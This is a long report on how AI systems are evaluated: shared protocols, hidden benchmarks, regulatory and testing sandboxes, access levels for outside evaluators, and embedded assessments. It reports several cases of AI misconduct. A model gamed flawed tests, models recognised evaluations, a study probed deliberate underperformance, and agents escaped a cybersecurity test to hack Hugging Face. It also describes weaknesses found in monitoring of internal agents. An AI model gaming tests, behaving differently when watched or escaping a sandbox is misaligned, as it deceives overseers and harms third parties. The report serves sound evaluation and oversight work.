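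Even within that scope, the Network has not decided whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. France's institute has suggested starting with light tests and going further only if the results could change a decision. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published before the document, lists other unsettled questions, including how flexible report templates should be and how to test a whole product instead of just its model.

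### Openness and secrecy

Anyone who wants to repeat a test needs its questions, but publishing them can help people misuse AI or let developers train their models on the answers. The best-practice document says little about this beyond noting that keeping questions private reduces the risk of such training. Canada's institute addresses the problem in a companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government's industry department.

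The post recommends publishing as much as possible but withholding dangerous content (such as questions about making weapons), methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and test items that developers might train on. Evaluators can still explain how they built and checked a secret test, and perhaps publish invented examples. The amount of detail also depends on the audience, so the public might get a general description, while governments and other trusted bodies get sensitive material under controls, and a developer gets enough detail to fix any weakness found.

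If an evaluator reports its exact prompts to a developer, and the developer trains its model to refuse them, the model will pass that test next time without necessarily being safer against similar attacks. The evaluator then needs new prompts to find out whether the model is safer.

ISED also recommends keeping some items of every benchmark secret, so that evaluators can compare a model's scores on the public and hidden items. A much higher score on the public items suggests that the model was trained on them. Hiding a few items isn't enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate large amounts of similar training material. The post concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially, but institutes still disagree about how much to withhold.

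AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a shared test with hidden items. Version 1.0 has about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, including violent crime, privacy and hate. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half for official tests. It grades each system on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent", mostly by comparing the system's rate of unacceptable answers with that of reference models.

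This arrangement lets companies compare their systems without seeing the official questions, but outsiders can't repeat the official test and have to trust MLCommons to run it properly. The prompts are also hard to keep secret when a developer hosts its own model, because every prompt then passes through the developer's computers. The institutes used 400 AILuminate prompts in their second exercise and put their test sets in a public repository. Other researchers can repeat the tests, but developers can also train on them.

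When a test is too dangerous to share, companies can still agree on how to report it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) designed STREAM for this purpose, beginning with chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, a developer should explain which threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how staff drew out the model's abilities, how the model's score compares with human performance, and how the result affected the developer's conclusion about risk. This makes a weak test easier for readers to notice, but it doesn't make scores comparable, because two companies can follow STREAM in full and still run completely different tests.

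### OpenAI's guidance

OpenAI published advice on third-party evaluations on 29 May 2026. OpenAI mainly recommends that reports state which of three claims they support: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. Each claim needs a different "harness", OpenAI's word for the tools, prompts and software around a model. Evaluators should use the strongest realistic harness to measure a model's best performance. When they test safeguards, they should give the test attacker the resources a real one would have. Otherwise, they may miss a serious weakness or, with an unrealistically large budget, exaggerate one.

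OpenAI also suggests reporting the cost per success where evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $5, an attacker should expect to pay about $250 per success. That is cheap for a valuable target, even though a 2% success rate sounds reassuring.

Organisations that run the same tasks with the same harness can still get very different results if they have different rules about cheating. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that GPT-5.4 could complete with a given reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

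OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline test of its models through Codex, its coding agent. This is sensible because many customers use the models that way. OpenAI also suggests using Codex's open-source version as a common harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. This is more questionable because developers may train their models to work well with their own tools, as Anthropic's trouble with message formats in 2025 suggests. OpenAI does allow for a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance, which would be fairer.

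OpenAI hopes its advice will inform national and international standards. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it cites its work with the US and UK institutes as a foundation for them.

### Are shared protocols more robust?

Shared protocols can help organisations find errors in each other's software and learn how much a score depends on the settings. Singapore might not have found its low mathematics score suspicious if it had worked alone. A company that tunes its model to its own private test may also do worse on another organisation's test.

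Developers have more reason to train their models for a shared test as more people use it, because a high score on a test that every buyer recognises can be worth much more in advertising than one on a private test that nobody else has heard of. The test items are also more likely to leak as more organisations hold them. Keeping the items hidden helps with leaks, but developers can still train on the style of question.

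Shared protocols are also slow to change, because every change needs agreement and makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Before their first exercise, the institutes suspected that the best models already scored too close to the top of GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 to be told apart, but they used both tests anyway because they wanted to learn about working together. The Network completed its first best-practice document about 20 months after it was founded, and the document mostly leaves out agents. METR can move faster because it controls its own tests. When it expanded its set of tasks and changed its software, it retested models under the new set-up to keep their scores comparable.

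The most serious weakness of a shared protocol is that everyone who uses it repeats its errors. If five organisations use a grader that accepts any answer with a warning at the top, their scores may agree closely and all be too favourable. Automated tests are also biased towards abilities that a machine can score easily. The Network warns evaluators about this bias and recommends combining automated tests with other methods.

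The o1 tests suggest that it would be good for every evaluator to run a common set of tests, to check that their methods agree, and then add tests of its own that the others haven't seen. If both institutes had used the US challenges, o1 would have looked clearly stronger than the older models. The UK's separate challenges gave a reason to doubt that.

### When the model recognises the test

Neither private nor shared tests work well if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In the third joint exercise, an agent asked to create a false identity and apply for a US social security number did so, but described the task as an "exercise" and advised using such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English across the two models. Unrealistic tools were often, but not always, the cause.

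OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a more capable model, showed signs of suspecting a test far more often. Apollo Research tested whether it would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developers to remove an ability or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and none of the comparison samples.

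A model may suspect a test and still behave normally, as GPT-5.5 appeared to, but evaluators often can't tell whether suspicion has changed its behaviour. For example, a model might break a rule in 10% of tasks when it suspects nothing but in only 1% when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 90% of test runs, evaluators will see it break the rule in about 1.9% of all runs (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%). In ordinary use, where it suspects nothing, the rate would be 10%, more than five times as high. If ten organisations ran the same protocol, they would estimate the 1.9% more precisely but still wouldn't find out the rate in ordinary use.

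Models may recognise shared tests more easily, because public benchmarks and descriptions of them can appear in training data. A company can build more realistic-looking tests from its own past work and monitor how a model behaves when staff use it for real tasks. Outsiders can check a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test if the developer gives them access, as OpenAI has done for METR and Apollo since GPT-5. The Network cautions that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and researchers cannot yet reliably measure how often that happens.

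## How do shared sandboxes work for ordinary businesses and public bodies?

The government institutes tested what models can do in general, but a hospital that wants software to summarise its medical reports needs to know whether a particular product will work on its own reports, for its own doctors. The product usually combines a bought-in model with the hospital's documents, databases and rules, and any of these can cause a mistake. Few hospitals, councils or small firms have staff who know how to test such a system, so several schemes let them share equipment, expertise or supervision.

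### One platform for several organisations

Waseem and colleagues built their shared platform at Tampere University's GPT Lab in Finland. The company DIMECC coordinated the work, and senior technical staff from three other companies, Bittium, Q4US and Solita, explained in interviews what they needed. Early trials of AI are often informal, and each team uses its own tools, so other teams can't easily compare or reuse the results.

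Suppose two companies want to know whether a language model can sort customer complaints. On the Tampere platform, each employee first registers, joins an organisation and chooses a role. The platform is designed to approve low-risk roles automatically and have a person decide on sensitive ones. Each company works in its own area, and the two can open a joint project in a third area.

Whenever someone requests a file or a model, the server first checks that person's identity, role, organisation and project. It refuses requests from one company's employees for the other company's files. In a joint test, both companies would send the same prompts to the same model. The design includes a component that runs the model and measures its output, the time it takes and the amount of text it processes. The companies would still have to agree on the prompts and the scoring, because the platform doesn't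 come with a shared protocol.

Finally, the platform records approvals and other important actions. Waseem and colleagues treat these records as part of the evidence, so that a later reviewer can find out who allowed a test and under what conditions. They observed that the companies cared more about this than about how advanced the AI features were.

The team tested the prototype by hand, working through the main tasks and trying to break the access rules, for example by requesting another organisation's resources. The platform refused these requests and logged the security-relevant events. This is good evidence that the basic separation works, but the team reported no joint evaluation of a real AI system. They only simulated the computing hardware that users could request, they had not finished the detailed tracing of experiments, and the database had problems when several users wrote to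 it at once. The prototype also sends prompts to outside providers such as OpenAI, so any company data in those prompts reaches the provider even if the platform keeps it from other companies.

### A common format for test results

Tampere's platform mainly controls who can do what, while the "AI technical sandbox" addresses the problem of testing tools producing results in incompatible forms. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) proposes it as a technical basis for learning from tests under the EU's AI Act. A firm could use the same kind of environment to test its own systems, produce evidence in a regulatory sandbox, or prepare for certification by an outside body. All tests would share a core specification, with extra requirements for sectors such as health. The results would be machine-readable, so an authority could compare many cases without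 reading hundreds of written reports.

*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* describes a partly finished sandbox. Staff describe their system in a questionnaire, and a language model turns the answers into a standard profile. Someone has to check the profile because the model sometimes gets the sector wrong or leaves out groups of people the system affects. A tester then chooses from ten tools for testing things like bias and resistance to jailbreaks. The software converts the results into one format and gives engineers, lawyers and officials different views of them.

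The firm being assessed may influence the choice of tests, which creates the same conflict of interest as an internal evaluation. The software doesn't remove this conflict, but its final report lists the chosen tests, so an official can see what the firm skipped.

The developers tried part of the software with an Italian start-up, whose assistant helps organisations assess the privacy risks of handling personal data. A group of EU-funded partners, EUSAIR, stood in for the public authority. The testers used StrongREJECT, the benchmark that OpenAI had used on Claude, and wrote another test of how well the assistant did its job with different models and languages. They found with StrongREJECT that some attacks worked. The start-up added safeguards, and the assistant did better when the testers ran the benchmark again.

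This was a useful result for the start-up, but the paper gives no scores and reports no test of the safeguards against new attacks. The testers ran both tests outside the software and imported the results. The trial therefore showed that the common format and the reports could handle two very different tests, but it didn't try out the questionnaire, the part of the software that runs tests, or the log meant to reveal tampering.

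### Regulatory sandboxes in practice

Britain's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, and by the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had one. The AI Act requires every EU country to set up at least one for AI. The original deadline was August 2026, but it is now August 2027.

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) sets out how such a scheme could work. A firm contacts a helpdesk, works out its system's risk category under the Act, and applies. If the authority admits the firm, it reviews a plan of what the firm wants to test and how long this will take. Officials then examine how the firm manages risks, handles data and keeps people in control of the system. They may never test the system themselves. If the case needs technical tests, outside experts usually run them or guide the firm through them, and the authority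 discusses the results. The process ends with an exit report, and the authority can share non-confidential findings with other countries.

The authority therefore sees internal documents and often test results, though it may not have a right to every detail of a proprietary model. In return, the firm gets advice and some legal protection. The authority can temporarily relax certain duties, such as keeping logs, if this doesn't endanger fundamental rights. Under Article 57, a firm that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith also avoids administrative fines under the Act. But the firm remains liable for any harm it causes, and the exit report is not a certificate.

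Some firms doubt this is enough. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe a fear that taking part won't protect a company from penalties under other laws, such as medical device rules. A detailed record of failed tests could also incriminate the company that produced it. They suggest that authorities treat early results as lessons instead of grounds for punishment. This would make firms more willing to share bad results, though an authority would still need to act if it learned of a serious danger to the public.

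Start-ups and small firms can use the core services of an EU sandbox for free. They still have to pay their own staff to prepare documents and answer questions, which may be expensive for a company with ten employees.

Very few firms have taken part so far. In August 2025, Spain had the only working AI sandbox among the 27 EU member states, and 16 countries had not announced any plans, according to a count cited in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, reports that the work covered data traceability, human oversight, error rates and demographic bias. Spain has since finished the project, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). A German pilot described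 by ZEVEDI (2026) had only two cases.

A sandbox with 12 participants can still help other firms if the authority publishes what it learned. AESIA used what it learned from the Spanish sandbox to write 16 guides to complying with the AI Act. These probably reach far more companies than the sandbox could, but a company can't learn from a guide whether its own system works.

EU countries are also trying to make sandboxes easier to join. On 4 December 2026, they agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. Under the agreement, governments should keep paperwork low for both firms and authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The agreement is a recommendation, so governments don't have to follow it.

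### Singapore's testing partnerships

Singapore has tested more applications by asking much less of participants. The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator. In February 2025, it started a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an airport chatbot, a tool that drafts emails for bankers, and an assistant for users of a public health service. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 12 of the 17 applications were for internal users.

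The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. IMDA didn't ask to see the results, and participants published case studies about their methods instead of their scores. Other companies can use the case studies to learn how to design a test, but customers can't find out how well an application did.

The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Testing takes place in the deployer's or the tester's own computing environment, and the scheme is neither an internal sandbox nor a regulatory one. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* explains that regulators may observe, but that participants can exclude them and should not expect regulatory certainty from taking part. The foundation provides guidance and introductions for free, but the testing firm may charge, and IMDA has been working on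 a partial subsidy.

Many pairs in the pilot needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours. In the permanent scheme, a test can last up to three months, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* reports that the scheme had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. This is more than Spain's 12, but the numbers are hard to compare because Spain's participants had to deal with detailed legal requirements.

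Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 pilot organisations. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except for general problems such as offensive content. A public benchmark has no questions about a bank's internal rules, so the testers used old records or wrote new cases, often with help from an AI model.

Another lesson was to test the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. At Changi General Hospital, an application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up care. The testing firm Softserve compared the final recommendations with an expert's. It also checked whether the application had extracted the right facts, and put those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the engineers know the fault came after the extraction step.

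Subject experts also had to help choose the scores. A standard measure of a summary's completeness may treat every fact as equally important. A colonoscopy summary that includes nine of ten facts but leaves out the number of polyps could score 90% and still be useless to the doctor.

Most testers used only a few hundred cases, which is too few to find rare faults reliably. Catching a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 given in a guest article in the pilot report. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of finding such a fault is only about 63%. The risk of missing rare faults is one reason organisations also need to monitor an application after they start using it.

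Public bodies took part in the pilot alongside businesses, and Singapore's government has also worked directly with a supplier. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* describes a sandbox of about four months in which government agencies and Google tried out agents that operate a computer. They chose three uses with different levels of risk, including automated quality testing. This kind of sandbox gives an agency experience of using agents on its own tasks, but the supplier helps run the trial and has an interest in its success.

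### Why a shared test rarely replaces a local one

A system that does well in a shared test can still do badly at a particular site, as Epic's sepsis model did at some hospitals. One reason is that sites have different data. A chatbot that answers from an organisation's documents may work well with a clear, consistent handbook but badly with memos that contradict each other.

Users also differ between countries. A Thai bank's technology company tested its chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Latin letters. A company in Malaysia worried that its customer service chatbot might offend local religious or racial sensitivities. A shared test written for other countries would probably miss both the Thai language variations and the Malaysian sensitivities.

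The workflow also affects how much harm a mistake does. If a tool drafts replies for an experienced member of staff, that person can correct an error before anyone else sees it. The same tool needs to be much more accurate if it sends replies straight to customers. An organisation has to find out whether its staff check the drafts or just approve them.

Many risks are common enough for organisations to test for them together. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* is a set of voluntary guidelines on five of them: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to trick the system. Participants in Singapore's sandbox don't have to follow it, but the organisers ask them to explain which parts they found irrelevant. Organisations could use a list like this as a common core and add local tests.

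Imagine that four town councils buy the same assistant, which answers residents' questions from council documents. Together they write 300 core questions about national benefit rules, privacy and attempts to trick the assistant. They agree on the model version, the settings, the scoring and a pass mark of 85%. Each council then writes 150 questions about its own services, based on past enquiries, and keeps them on its own computers. Two of the councils get these results:

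| Council | Common core (300 questions) | Local supplement (150 questions) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 282 correct (94%) | 138 correct (92%) | 93% |
| B | 282 correct (94%) | 107 correct (71%) | 86% |

Council B's combined score is high enough to pass, but the 95% confidence interval for its local score is about 64% to 79%, well below the pass mark. The councils should therefore require the assistant to pass each part separately. When staff at Council B read the wrong answers, they find that the assistant often quotes old parking rules that nobody had removed from the database.

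If a question takes 15 minutes to write and check, four councils that each prepared 450 questions alone would need 450 hours in total. Sharing the core cuts this to 225. The councils should repeat the core test whenever the supplier changes the model, and each council should repeat its local test whenever it makes major changes to its documents. They shouldn't use the local scores to rank the councils, because one council's questions may be harder than another's.

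Council B can tell the others about the outdated parking rules without showing them any residents' enquiries. The other councils may have old documents in their databases too, so the group adds a core test in which the assistant gets two versions of an invented rule and has to use the current one.

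## What must a company share, and on what terms, for outsiders to test properly?

The four councils could test their assistant just by asking it questions. An outsider usually needs much deeper access to find out whether a frontier model has a dangerous ability, or whether a company would notice an AI agent misbehaving inside its network. But that access can expose trade secrets or information that would help criminals, so the company and the evaluator have to agree on what to share and how to protect it.

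Evaluators with too little access to a model can miss a dangerous ability it has (a false negative) or judge it more dangerous than it is (a false positive). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access to the model, more information about it and more time can reduce both errors.

### What each level of access adds

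The first row of the table covers what any customer can use. The last row comes from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which argues that evaluators should work inside companies.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | Wrong conclusion it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product, with its safeguards and usage limits | The product refuses a request that it actually answers |
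| Black-box | Answers from unreleased versions, sometimes with safeguards off | The model can't do something, when it is only refusing |
| Grey-box | The probabilities behind each answer, and the chance to train the model further | A rare or hidden behaviour never happens |
| White-box | The model's internal calculations | A model that deliberately does badly lacks the ability |
| Model information | Details of training, safeguards and internal tests | Memorised answers show real skill |
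| Live systems, logs and staff | Evidence of how the company uses and supervises its models | Safeguards work in practice because they look sound on paper |

An evaluator who has only the public interface can't test a model until customers have it. The product's filters may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may allow too few runs for a reliable result.

Black-box access lets an evaluator prompt a model but not inspect its internals. It is more useful if the company also provides a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning and a way to switch off the classifiers. The reasoning might show that the model withheld an answer it could have given. But an evaluator cannot try every prompt, and may still miss a dangerous ability by choosing poor ones.

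Grey-box access gives evaluators a limited view of what happens before an answer appears, such as the probability a language model gives each possible next token before choosing one. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing a secret three-token password. An evaluator who asks 200 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.999²⁰⁰). An evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate the risk directly. If each token in the password has a 10% chance of following the previous one, the whole password has a chance of 0.1³, or one in 1,000. This method suits short answers, because a long set of instructions can be worded in too many ways to add up all their probabilities.

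Grey-box access can also let evaluators train the model further. A model that has learned to refuse may start answering after some training on the evaluators' own examples, which gives a better estimate of the most it can do.

With white-box access, researchers can look for internal patterns that appear when a model lies, or change its calculations to see whether a hidden ability emerges. These methods could catch a model that fails a test on purpose, even when its answers might look like genuine mistakes. But the evidence for them comes from openly available models. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model by January 2026.

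Information about a model helps the evaluator interpret its answers. The model may score high only because its training data included the test questions, or low only because its system prompt instructs it to avoid biology. Knowing about safeguards also prevents false positives. For example, SecureBio might have overstated the danger to the public if it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra only with the classifiers switched off.

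Evaluators also need time to use all this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. On a short deadline, evaluators mostly reuse old tests and can't repeat the ones that went wrong. But during a longer testing period, the company may change the model so much before release that the results no longer apply.

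Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest matching access to the stakes. Black-box access and basic information might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access and more detail would suit a model much more capable than the last, and white-box access would suit a release that depends on the outsiders' results. They think companies could offer the middle level now without much security risk. They warn that one kind of access can't fully replace another. For example, an evaluator with the entire training set but only black-box access to the model would struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

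Developers have been more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) advises companies to share "only the minimum information necessary". This works when an evaluator repeats a known test, but it works poorly for an open investigation, because nobody knows at the start what information will be necessary. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would instead have the company grant requests for relevant information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would tell the evaluator.

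### The first evaluators inside companies

Outsiders with white-box access to a finished model still can't see how its developer uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release isn't enough, because some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the company uses the model internally. Apollo Research does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the hacking incidents of 2026 did begin inside companies' own test environments.

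In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the company's offices, where they can test live systems, read internal records and question staff.

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR evaluator spent three weeks testing part of the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them within a day. METR said another would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that working inside the company helped.

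The second followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had planned to stay for two days but needed longer to clarify how OpenAI had put together the data and to ask for fuller records. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message board entries. They relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, which cost about $400,000, but the agents were often unreliable.

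The team investigating why the agents misbehaved had serious gaps in its evidence. It could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

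Both assessments were small, but Anthropic's problems were not unique. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and had also found new weaknesses.

### What company leaders promised

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September on an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to host an outside review team and give it desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

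By mid-October, Anthropic was working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this material on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in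 which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That promise is much easier to keep because, unlike Altman's, it doesn't require employee-level access.

### Seven choices

A promise of "employee-level access" leaves many questions open. Charnock, Williams and colleagues identify seven that companies and evaluators have to answer, and recommend a starting point for each.

| Question | Recommendation |
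|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intend |
| How should they gather evidence? | From systems, staff and documents, with access equal to that of employees doing similar work |
| How long should they stay? | Continuously |
| When should assessments happen, if not continuously? | At regular intervals, and after serious incidents or major changes |
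| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection, agreed in advance |
| What should they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months, followed by the company's response |
| Who should hear about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

The three sources of evidence are useful mainly as checks on each other. A policy might require staff to review every alert within an hour. The logs would show whether they do, and the staff could explain why some alerts go unread.

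Continuous assessment is the most demanding recommendation, and neither of the first two cases tested it. The argument for it is that companies change their models and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. There are precedents in other industries. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two inspectors at every plant. Evaluators who stay for years may become too friendly with the staff, so the paper suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

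A company that is assessed only by invitation can choose moments when it expects good results. Unannounced visits would give a more accurate picture, but they are hard to arrange when evaluators need vetting, laptops and supervision. A fixed schedule with extra visits after incidents is a reasonable compromise, though evaluators would still depend on the company to report incidents.

The paper recommends giving companies only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Amodei's version would cover commercially sensitive material but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This right may be quite broad in practice, since Anthropic heavily redacted METR's autumn study to keep information from competitors.

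Evaluators also need a way to raise concerns elsewhere if the company ignores them. METR's account of its first visit to Anthropic doesn't describe a formal process for this. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose eventually letting evaluators take the most serious unresolved problems to a government body, but they accept that this could discourage companies from taking part while the assessments are voluntary.

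### Protecting secrets and dangerous information

An embedded evaluator may overhear conversations or learn how engineers solve problems, and could later take this knowledge to a competitor. Companies can reduce the risk by providing the laptops, keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and checking what they take out of the building. Similarly, lawyers in US patent cases may have to examine a rival's source code on a secured computer without taking copies. Evaluators could also agree not to work for a competitor for a fixed period afterwards. With strong enough restrictions, they might pose less risk than the company's own engineers, who may be able to join a rival straight away. But the restrictions make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts, and a company that controls evaluators' notes too tightly could stop them from reporting what they found.

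The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, need stronger protection. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. If evaluators have deep remote access, someone who stole their passwords might reach the same systems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest an interface that lets evaluators study a model while its weights stay on the company's servers. Evaluators could also work on site. Accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything evaluators do would limit the damage from a stolen password. Even grey-box access carries some risk, because the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal details of its design.

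Test records can contain dangerous information, such as details about a pathogen or a weakness in the safeguards. A company can remove hazardous details that don't affect the result, and show the rest only to evaluators with strong security. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to show they can protect sensitive material before they receive it. This is sensible, but it favours large organisations over small university groups that might have the right expertise. UK AISI lists how much evaluators should tell others about their methods as one of the questions still unresolved.

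### Legal protection for testers

Testing safeguards can look like an attack. An evaluator who tries to get a model to produce forbidden material may break the company's terms of service, and one who tests its security without permission may break hacking laws. Evaluators who fear this might test less or soften their conclusions.

The usual remedy is a safe harbour, in which the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing within an agreed scope. Some researchers also want companies to promise not to suspend testers' accounts. A contractual safe harbour protects only the people it covers, and it can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose systems the tester damages. Testers therefore need clear limits on what they may attack.

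Independent researchers with no contract face more legal risk. At a 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections cover tests of software security but need to be extended explicitly to tests for problems such as bias, discrimination and toxic output.

The company also takes on legal risk, because evaluators' records could become evidence in a lawsuit. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An agreement can require evaluators to tell the company about any legal demand for their records, where the law allows it, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. It should also preserve evaluators' right to report wrongdoing to the authorities. These terms don't remove the risk completely, and a company can avoid it by refusing outside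 assessment, which is a weakness of any voluntary scheme.

### When rivals exchange information

Competition law restricts agreements that reduce competition between rivals. In the US and the EU, companies can break it by sharing commercially sensitive information, such as future prices or product plans. Safety testing isn't unlawful in itself, but two developers that tested each other's unreleased models might learn about launch dates, costs and new features. OpenAI and Anthropic faced less of this risk in 2025 because they tested models that were already public.

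An independent evaluator can collect information from each company separately and publish only what the others may see, as METR did with four developers. Similarly, before a merger closes, the companies share competitively sensitive information only in a clean room, an isolated environment that logs access and prevents anyone from removing the material.

An intermediary doesn't make every exchange lawful. If the evaluator told one developer about another's product plans, that would raise the same legal problem as the developers sharing them directly. Companies also need separate legal advice if they want to act on the results together, for example by agreeing to delay their next models, because such an agreement could restrict competition even if they exchanged no secrets.

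### Staff time and cost

Engineers have to set up accounts, lawyers have to review documents, and someone has to answer the evaluators' questions. A company can appoint one person to coordinate this, and standard contracts would save both sides from negotiating everything again. Much of the other work is like onboarding a new employee. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect the benefits to far outweigh the burden. They point out that the Hugging Face incident slowed OpenAI's model development and cost it a great deal, but they don't estimate how often an assessment would prevent such an incident.

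The burden on evaluators may be harder to reduce because few organisations can do this work, and staff working inside one company can't test another company's models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

### Testing without revealing either side's secrets

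Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions about weapons and a company has a secret model. If the company runs the test on its own computers, it can read the questions. If it gives the model to the evaluator, the evaluator could copy it. Running the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read, can keep both secret.

The two sides first agree on a program that will ask the model the questions, grade the answers and release only the score. They load the program into the enclave, and the chip produces a signed fingerprint of it. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on. The company then sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The program runs the test and releases the score, and neither side sees the other's material.

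They still have to trust the chip's maker and check the program carefully, because a faulty program could leak the secrets. The company could also supply a different model from the one it plans to release. The enclave can help guard against this by also reporting a fingerprint of the model, but the evaluator needs a reliable way to compare that fingerprint with the released version.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The government institutes discovered faulty tasks and bad grading by reading transcripts, which an enclave that releases only a score would hide. The two sides could first run the program on a public model with invented questions and read all the output. This would catch many errors in the program, but not mistakes in the secret questions.

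Secure enclaves are not yet easy to use for large tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues say that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient and less cumbersome. An enclave also suits only tests that a program can run, so it can't replace an interview with an engineer or an inspection of a company's monitoring.

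### What to settle before testing starts

A workable agreement should settle:

- which claim the evaluators will test, and which models and systems it covers;
- what access they have from the first day, how they can ask for more, and how quickly the company must reply;
- how long they have, and what happens if the company changes the model during the test;
- where they keep their notes and data, and when they must delete them;
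- which actions the safe harbour covers, and what to do about a court order;
- what the company may redact, and whether it can withdraw before publication;
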